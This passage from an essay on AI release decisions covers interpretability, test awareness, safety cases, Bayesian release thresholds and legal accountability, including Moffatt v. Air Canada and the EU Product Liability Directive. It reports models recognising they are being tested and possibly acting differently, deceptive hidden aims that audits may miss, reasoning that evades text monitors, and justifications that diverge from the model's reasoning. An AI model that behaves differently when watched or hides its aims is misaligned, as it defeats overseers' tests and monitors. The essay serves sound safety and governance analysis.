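- the alignment assessment, which is where findings about internals enter

The same report lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

Only models' behaviour has visibly changed the company's overall risk rating. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from misaligned models very low, though not negligible. Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) raised the rating for risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic released that model too.

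The November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains a more ambitious measurement. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

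cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in size or even in direction. The objection is sound. A model might respond to a suspected test by writing a more careful report, or by leaving alone a file it would otherwise have deleted, and only the second would hide a danger. The steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 suggests how to find out: suppress the awareness, run the same scenarios again and report how often the model misbehaves.

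Even with a good measurement, someone has to judge how much it matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic's risk ratings are ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company collects a lot of data and then decides by overall impression whether a threshold has been crossed. He thinks most of the decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is low. But an outsider cannot check an overall impression or tell what finding would have changed it.

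### How much to expect from interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people should not deploy very powerful AI systems without understanding how they work. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI models, and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027. He worried that very powerful systems would arrive before such a scan was ready, and wanted companies and governments to speed up the research.

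In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubted that any current method of studying a model's behaviour or internals would become reliable enough to rule out deception. Failing to find a deceptive aim inside a model is weak evidence that it has none if the tools leave much of the model unexplained. Nanda still valued interpretability as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy", which helps as long as it provides some evidence and doesn't fail in the same cases as the other layers.

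Amodei and Nanda both want more interpretability research but disagree about how much assurance it can provide. A scan that detects most problems would support a confident release. If interpretability is only one of several layers of safeguards, it cannot support that confidence by itself, though it may still catch a fault that the other layers missed.

The research teams' work has since moved towards Nanda's position. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to problems on which it can measure progress. Nanda named the Sonnet 4.5 study as an influence in a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. At Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift, from trying to fully understand models'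 mechanisms to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey says the team could not wait because Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents that have already happened. Lindsey's team therefore concentrates on monitoring activations and finding the causes of bad behaviour, alongside basic science. A developer that has to decide on a release this winter cannot count on having the complete understanding that the earlier programme sought.

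*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes judging interpretability research by whether its findings lead people to do something, outside interpretability itself, that they would not otherwise have done. The paper also considers how precisely the researchers specified that action and how well they tested it. Tracing the foreign-language answers to particular training data does well on this standard because developers learned from it what to remove. A measurement of test awareness does worse until somebody states what value would delay a release.

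Orgad and colleagues also want interpretability methods compared with simpler ones. They cite a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. The same comparison would be useful in a release decision, because a finding adds little if ten more ordinary tests would have revealed the same fault. Such comparisons are not yet common. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey 617 papers on explaining models and found that 77% proposed new methods, while only 11% included user studies.

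Orgad and colleagues go further than Nanda in arguing that alignment cannot be fully established without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve, and behaviour alone does not establish that. If they are right, and Nanda is right about the limits of interpretability tools, nobody can currently fully establish that a frontier model is aligned. A developer that releases one has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

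### A place in the safety case

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Builders of aircraft and nuclear plants already write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. OpenAI's November document made safety cases part of how the company manages risk from training to release.

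The September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Interpretability could contribute to the safeguards by monitoring activations, and it could help investigators find the causes of incidents. It could also support claims about the tests themselves, though its support is weaker for some claims than for others.

| Claim in the safety case | Evidence from interpretability | What remains open |
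|---|---|---|
| Test results predict behaviour in real use | Misbehaviour stays rare when researchers suppress test awareness | Whether they suppressed all of it |
| Monitors will catch dangerous actions | Probes detect the relevant concepts on new tasks | Faults that involve other concepts |
| The developer found the cause of an incident | Removing the suspected training data removes the behaviour | Other causes of similar behaviour |
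| The model has no dangerous hidden aim | An audit of its internals found none | Whether the audit would have found one |

Interpretability gives the least support to the last claim, which is the one people most want. A careful safety case would also argue that if the model did have such an aim, sandboxes and monitors would probably stop it from causing a catastrophe. Anthropic's August report takes this form, with separate claims that misalignment is unlikely and that its harm would probably be contained.

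A safety case can also include promises from the developer. Given the Hugging Face incident, an obvious one would be to keep every model that has run with significant access, so that investigators can rerun it and examine its activations.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous fault. A test detects 80% of such faults and gives a false alarm for 5% of sound models. The test finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, the remaining chance of a fault is

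P(fault | clean) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

Let B be the benefit of releasing a sound model and H the harm of releasing a faulty one, both compared with not releasing. If p is the chance of a fault, release is better on average when

(1 − p)B > pH, which means H/B < (1 − p)/p

If the chance of a fault is 2.3%, release is justified only if the harm from a fault would be less than about 43 times the benefit. If the test detects only 30% of faults, the chance of a fault after a clean result is 7.6%, and the harm must be less than about 12 times the benefit.

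| | No test | Test detects 80% | Test detects 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault after a clean result | 10% | 2.3% | 7.6% |
| Release favoured if harm is below | 9 × benefit | 43 × benefit | 12 × benefit |
| Chance of a fault after an alarm | | 64% | 40% |

An interpretability finding can change a release decision without revealing a fault in the model. Suppose a model behaves safely in a set of tempting scenarios that catches 80% of dangerous models when they don't recognise it as a test. Researchers then look inside the model, find that it did recognise the test, and estimate that the scenarios would catch only 30% of dangerous models that do. The model's behaviour is now much weaker evidence that it is safe. If the harm from releasing a dangerous model would be 20 times the benefit of releasing a safe one, the finding could reverse a decision to release.

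The bottom row shows why the weaker test can still be worth running. An alarm from it raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 40%, which is ample reason to stop and investigate. The size of this increase depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the test flagged 20% of sound models instead of 5%, an alarm would raise the chance to only about 14%.

A second test helps most if it fails in different cases. Suppose a behavioural test and an audit of internals each detect 80% of faults and flag 5% of sound models, with independent errors. Two clean results leave about a 0.5% chance that the model is faulty, and the limit rises to about 200. If the audit instead misses and flags exactly the same models as the behavioural test, the chance stays at the 2.3% left by one clean result. The difference illustrates Nanda's condition that the layers should not fail together.

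The detection rate is uncertain. If auditors found 8 of 10 planted faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, which puts the limit between 15 and 285. If the possible harm is catastrophic, say 1,000 times the benefit, the test has to detect more than 99.1% of faults. To show this with 95% confidence, auditors would have to find about 350 planted faults without missing one, and real faults would have to be no harder to find than planted ones. No audit described here comes close to this, so a developer facing harm on that scale would also need a lower prior chance of a fault or safeguards that limit the harm.

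### Who sets the other numbers

Interpretability can supply the detection rate and the false-alarm rate if researchers have tested the method on models with known faults. It also helps correct the detection rates of other tests. The 10% prior has to come from elsewhere, such as experience with similar models and knowledge of how the developer trained this one. One competent expert could put the prior at 2% and another at 20%. After a clean result from the better test, the first would accept harm up to about 233 times the benefit, and the second only up to 19 times.

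Outside experts can check these estimates if they have access. METR independently reviewed Anthropic's 2025 risk report. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes bringing in four organisations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire) to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It partly addresses a complaint by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by Henry, that the evidence needed to forecast the next few months is "closely held proprietary information".

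Expertise does not settle whose harms and benefits to count in H and B, just as a lender's reliability did not. Suppose a company would gain 1 billion euros from releasing a sound model and lose 20 billion from releasing a faulty one. Everyone else together would gain 1 billion in the first case and lose 100 billion in the second. The company's ratio of H to B is 20, which is below the limit of 43, so a clean result from the better test favours release. The ratio for everyone, including the company, is 120 to 2, or 60, which is above the limit and counts against release.

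At present, people inside AI companies mostly decide whether to release a frontier model. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. These people know enough to make the decision and have the formal power to stop a release. But most of the people who would be harmed did not choose these decision-makers and cannot remove them. Legal liability could make a company take more account of other people's losses, but only losses that a court could later make it pay for.

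Lazar's requirement that those who govern have proper authority applies most clearly to deciding how much risk is acceptable. A legislature, or a regulator answerable to one, has a better claim to set that limit than the developer or its auditors. It could set a maximum chance of catastrophic harm, or require developers to publish the prior, the detection rates and the values of H and B behind each release. The developer would still have to supply most of the evidence, since it has the model. If its safety case relied on an 80% detection rate, the regulator could ask to see the planted faults that the auditors missed.

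## Making someone answerable for the outcome

A regulator can examine a developer's safety case before a release, but if the case turns out to be wrong, somebody should have to answer for the harm. Somebody should also have to answer when a lender refuses an applicant because of another customer's debt. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum and possible consequences as well as an explanation.

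Even if the lender explains perfectly how the 9,000-euro debt lowered her estimate, the applicant still has to know whether to complain to the lender, the credit bureau that reported the debt, or the company that built the model. Somebody must have kept her file as it stood on the day of the refusal. Her complaint has to reach a forum that can obtain the file and has staff who understand it. The forum needs a standard, such as a duty to confirm large debts with the creditor, to tell whether the lender was careless or unlucky. It also needs the power to order a new decision or compensation.

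The record needs the most planning. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, point out that a doctor who is sued over a diagnosis can give her reasons even if she wrote nothing down, though she may misremember them. A computer system keeps only what its designers set it up to keep. If the lender never recorded applicants' ages, nobody can later check whether its model used something else as a stand-in for age. Courts can deal with such gaps, for example by assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it.

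Doshi-Velez and colleagues also describe when people expect an explanation from a decision-maker. The decision must have affected somebody else, there must be some reason to suspect a mistake, and knowing about the mistake must be useful. In law, this knowledge is usually useful because a court can then assign blame or award compensation.

### Explanation, statistics and proof

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare three tools for accountability: explanation, evidence of how well a system performs overall, and formal guarantees, which are mathematical proofs that a system has some property. The table applies their comparison to the loan.

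| Tool | What it could establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Her recorded debt lowered her estimate | Whether the model treats applicants well overall |
| Performance evidence | The lender approves equally creditworthy men and women at the same rate | Whether it treated her correctly |
| Formal guarantee | The software applies the same limit to everyone | Whether 0.60 is a fair limit |

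Explanations are most useful when nobody can fully specify the aim in advance and the inputs may be wrong. Performance evidence works well when people can measure the outcome and waiting for some bad results is acceptable. Formal guarantees are best where they are possible, as in encryption, but most problems are too loosely defined for them.

A formal guarantee proves only that software meets its specification, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues are too generous when they call such guarantees a form of "perfect accountability". If the lender's specification sets a higher limit for women, a perfect proof confirms that the software discriminates as specified. The people who wrote the specification still have to answer for it, and none of the three tools identifies them or holds them responsible.

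### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be nobody to identify. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could control or foresee.
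3. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines cause.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up these machines, so society would have to face the gap. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who observes that engineering rarely meets the traditional conditions of control and knowledge anyway, because many people contribute at different times.

One reply is that people control the decision to use the machine. A lender may not know which applicants its model will wrongly refuse, but it knows there will be some, much as someone who keeps a tiger knows it may bite without knowing whom. Sven Nyholm makes a similar argument, in which automated systems act in collaboration with people who supervise and can stop them. This reply is convincing when the lender took a careless risk. But a lender that tested its model thoroughly and had good reason to use it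 may be responsible for taking the risk without deserving blame for the error.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias's problem is four separate problems. People may be unable to find anyone who deserves blame, to get reasons from those involved, to hold officials to account, or to make engineers and users feel obliged to prevent harm. Explanations mainly help people get reasons. John Danaher welcomes some gaps because they can spare people blame for tragic choices, such as who gets the last kidney. But a patient who doesn't get the kidney still has an interest in someone defending the choice.

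Explanation can close the gap only if people receive it in time to act on it. If the lender learns in March that its model marks down applicants with certain surnames and still uses the model in April, it can't plead ignorance about the April refusals. The explanation made the lender responsible by giving it knowledge it could act on. An explanation that arrives after the harm can't give anyone control they lacked at the time.

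An explanation given after a decision can show how several people contributed to it. Suppose the credit bureau confused two customers with the same name, the developer left out a check for such mistakes, a manager approved the model without asking about them, and a loan officer signed the refusal. A complete causal account would include all four, and the refusal might not have happened if any one of them had acted differently. But the account would not settle who should have caught the mistake, because that depends on who had been assigned the job.

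### Blame on the nearest person

If nobody has been assigned to answer for the outcome, the loan officer is likely to get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish describes this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

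One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane, killing all 228 people on board. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish emphasises that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, then returned control to them in an emergency.

A loan officer can be in a similar position on an ordinary day. If he has to decide 96 applications in eight hours, he has five minutes for each, but phoning a creditor might take 20. An explanation that names the debt may even make his position worse, because the lender can then say that the officer had the relevant information and failed to act on it.

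Operators are sometimes at fault. If the officer had the creditor's letter and an hour to read it, he should answer for ignoring it. A forum should therefore ask whether the operator had the time, information and authority to prevent the error. If he lacked any of these, it should question whoever designed his job.

### Responsibility without explanation

The law can also make someone pay without deciding who deserves blame. Under strict liability, a person who causes a certain kind of harm must compensate the victim even if he took every care. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that the defendant's explanation for his actions then doesn't affect whether he is liable.

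Making someone answerable for the outcome can improve decisions as well as compensate people. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 200 applicants a year, costing each of them 300 euros. Checking debts would cost the lender 30,000 euros and prevent 150 of these errors, saving applicants 45,000 euros. The lender has no financial reason to check if it never pays for its errors. Having to compensate applicants would give it one, because checking would then save it 15,000 euros, even if nobody can explain its model.

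Courts can decide liability without an explanation of the technology, even where liability depends on carelessness. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, even if they had already travelled. According to another page on the website, the reduction did not apply after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused the reduction.

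In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

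Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and Rivers did not need to know to decide the case. The airline owed its customers reasonable care, the chatbot's answer was misleading, and the airline could not explain why customers should trust one page of its site more than another. Air Canada also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers assumed the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of 380 Canadian dollars per flight.

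Rivers awarded 650.88 dollars in damages, which came to 812.02 with interest and fees. His own figures support damages 20 dollars higher. He used 1,630.36 dollars as the total for the two tickets, but their prices, 794.98 and 845.38 dollars, add up to 1,640.36. He also overstated one of the reduced fares by 10 dollars. Anyone can find these errors because he listed every fare, charge and tax.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* carries little legal weight. The law professor Steve Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The chatbot's error was also easy to identify because its answer contradicted Air Canada's own policy. A model's estimate of someone's chance of repaying a loan can't be checked against a policy in the same way.

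### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI systems, whether people install the software or use it online (Council of the EU, 2024). A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive also answers Matthias on who pays, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.

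If an app recommends far too much insulin to a woman with diabetes and she ends up in hospital, she has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But the directive makes this easier in several ways.

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require it in an understandable form and can restrict who sees trade secrets.
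- If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the app was defective. It does the same if she shows that the app lacked logging that safety law required to protect against this kind of harm.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for example because the technology is so complex, she only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

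The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, or even how its workings make her case hard to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In most countries it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The last presumption will help more in some countries than in others. The directive notes that national courts often demand a high degree of probability, which is clearly harder to satisfy than "likely". Where courts already accept any probability above 50%, the difference could be small. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national legislation, says that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

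Explanation becomes more important after the victim has been compensated. Suppose a defective model from another company caused the app's error, and her damages are 50,000 euros. She can claim the full amount from either the app's maker or the model's supplier. If the app's maker pays, it can try to recover some of the money from the supplier. The two companies will then argue about what went wrong inside the system, and unlike the victim, they have the data and engineers to do so.

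EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, by Reed Smith's count. Twelve countries had draft legislation, and five had made no known progress. On 4 December, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*, "New product liability"). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

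The directive would not help our loan applicant even if every country were ready. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but financial loss or discrimination alone does not trigger liability. The same limit applies to AI agents that spend money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan's customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. It also reports that the directive makes companies that sell agents under their own brand liable for injuries but not for lost money.

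The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left. Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers were split in October 2026 over whether to revive such rules. For now, the applicant's best route to compensation is probably Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers losses caused by a breach of data protection law, such as the rule that personal data must be accurate.

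### Systems of many agents

Assigning responsibility is harder when several AI agents share the work. Suppose the lender uses one agent to collect bank statements, another to search for debts, a third to assess the application and a fourth to write the letter. Each keeps a log. A year later, a court asks why the lender refused the applicant.

Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, warns that such logs may survive after people have lost the ability to read them together. Many khipus, the knotted cords on which the Incas kept records, have outlasted the institutions whose members could read them. Tallam distinguishes three problems that call for different responses.

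| Problem | Example from the loan | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Nobody saved the result of the debt search | Recover it, or be less confident |
| Ambiguous evidence | The search found two debts, and it is unclear which one the assessment used | Review the case and let people dispute it |
| Unreadable evidence | Thousands of log entries exist, but nobody can tell which belong to this refusal | Block or restrict the action |

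Avoiding the third problem requires records that show who asked for the action, on whose authority, within what limits, with what evidence and software, and with what result, so that a later reader doesn't have to rely on the memories of the people who ran the system. The records should also separate the evidence the agents used from evidence they could have used and evidence they had no permission to see. If the applicant's creditor had sent a letter to a folder the agents couldn't open, "no proof of repayment found" would be true but misleading.

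The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often records become unreadable. Its third category also overlaps with the first, since a shared case number on every log entry would solve much of the problem in this example. But a judge still couldn't learn from a case number what "status 7" meant in last year's software. Readability also depends on the reader, so a log that the lender's engineers can follow may be useless to a court. The lender could test this by asking an outside auditor to reconstruct one old refusal without help from the staff.

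### Models that defend their own decisions

If a language model wrote the refusal letter, the forum could also question the model. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (September 2026), Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert tested how well models answer such questions. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clear answer. A judge model identified the type of argument each model had used and asked the standard critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, for example, the judge might ask how likely the consequences are. Two judge models then scored whether the answers were believable, relevant and sufficient.

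The models failed on at least one criterion in 18.2% of the scored defences. GPT-5.4 failed in 1.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed in 54.8% and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%. Models weakened their claims under questioning more often than they contradicted themselves, which was rare. Weakening a claim lowered the score even when the objection deserved a concession, a problem Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge. A loan officer who learns that the debt belongs to someone else should back down, and a test should not reward him for standing firm.

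Comparing models' reasoning with their final justifications is more useful. In at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model whose reasoning could be read used one type of argument while reasoning and another when justifying its answer. The justifications were also slightly harder to defend. A lender's letter might therefore give different grounds from those in the reasoning that preceded the decision. Nobody outside OpenAI could check this for GPT-5.4, the model with the fewest failures, because its reasoning was encrypted.

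Despite the paper's title, a high score would not make a model accountable. The model faces no consequences if its defence fails, and no affected person took part in the questioning. The lender could still use the method to find weak letters before sending them, as long as a person remains responsible for the letters' contents.

### A template for the loan case

Before it refuses anyone, the lender should decide who will answer for the outcome. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The code is meant for developers of the most capable models, but a lender can divide responsibility the same way. The template below uses these four roles, and the lender would add a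 name and a deputy to each.

| Question | Entry for the loan |
|---|---|
| Who approved the model? | The head of lending, who signed the approval and owns the risk of its errors |
| Who oversees that decision? | The board's risk committee, which approved the 0.60 limit and can suspend the model |
| Who monitors the model? | The risk team, which reports errors by group every month |
| Who checks their work? | An auditor who doesn't report to the head of lending |
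| Who may reverse a refusal? | A senior loan officer who took no part in it, within five working days and without asking permission |
| By what standard? | The debts are the applicant's, the same limit applies to everyone, and the officer considers any new evidence |
| What does the lender log? | The file as it stood, the source of each figure, the versions of the model and rules, the estimate, the explanation sent, and every human action, all under one case number |
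| Who hears a further complaint? | The data protection authority or a court, with access to the log |
| Who pays for an error? | The lender pays the applicant first, whether or not anyone was at fault, and then recovers what it can from its suppliers |

Suppose the applicant proves that the 9,000 euros belongs to another customer and that she owes only 2,000. The senior officer corrects the file, the estimate rises to 0.67, and he approves the loan. By then she has borrowed 10,000 euros elsewhere for a year at 9% interest instead of the lender's 6%, to be repaid in one sum at the end. The error has cost her 300 euros in extra interest, which the lender pays.

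The log shows that the credit bureau supplied the wrong record and that the lender skipped its own check. Under their contract, they might each owe half of the 300 euros, but the applicant doesn't have to wait while they argue about who pays. The risk team then searches the log for other refusals with the same kind of mismatch. If it finds 40, the lender has to reopen all of them, including those of people who never complained. The head of lending has to explain the skipped check to the risk committee, which can stop automatic refusals until the lender has fixed it.
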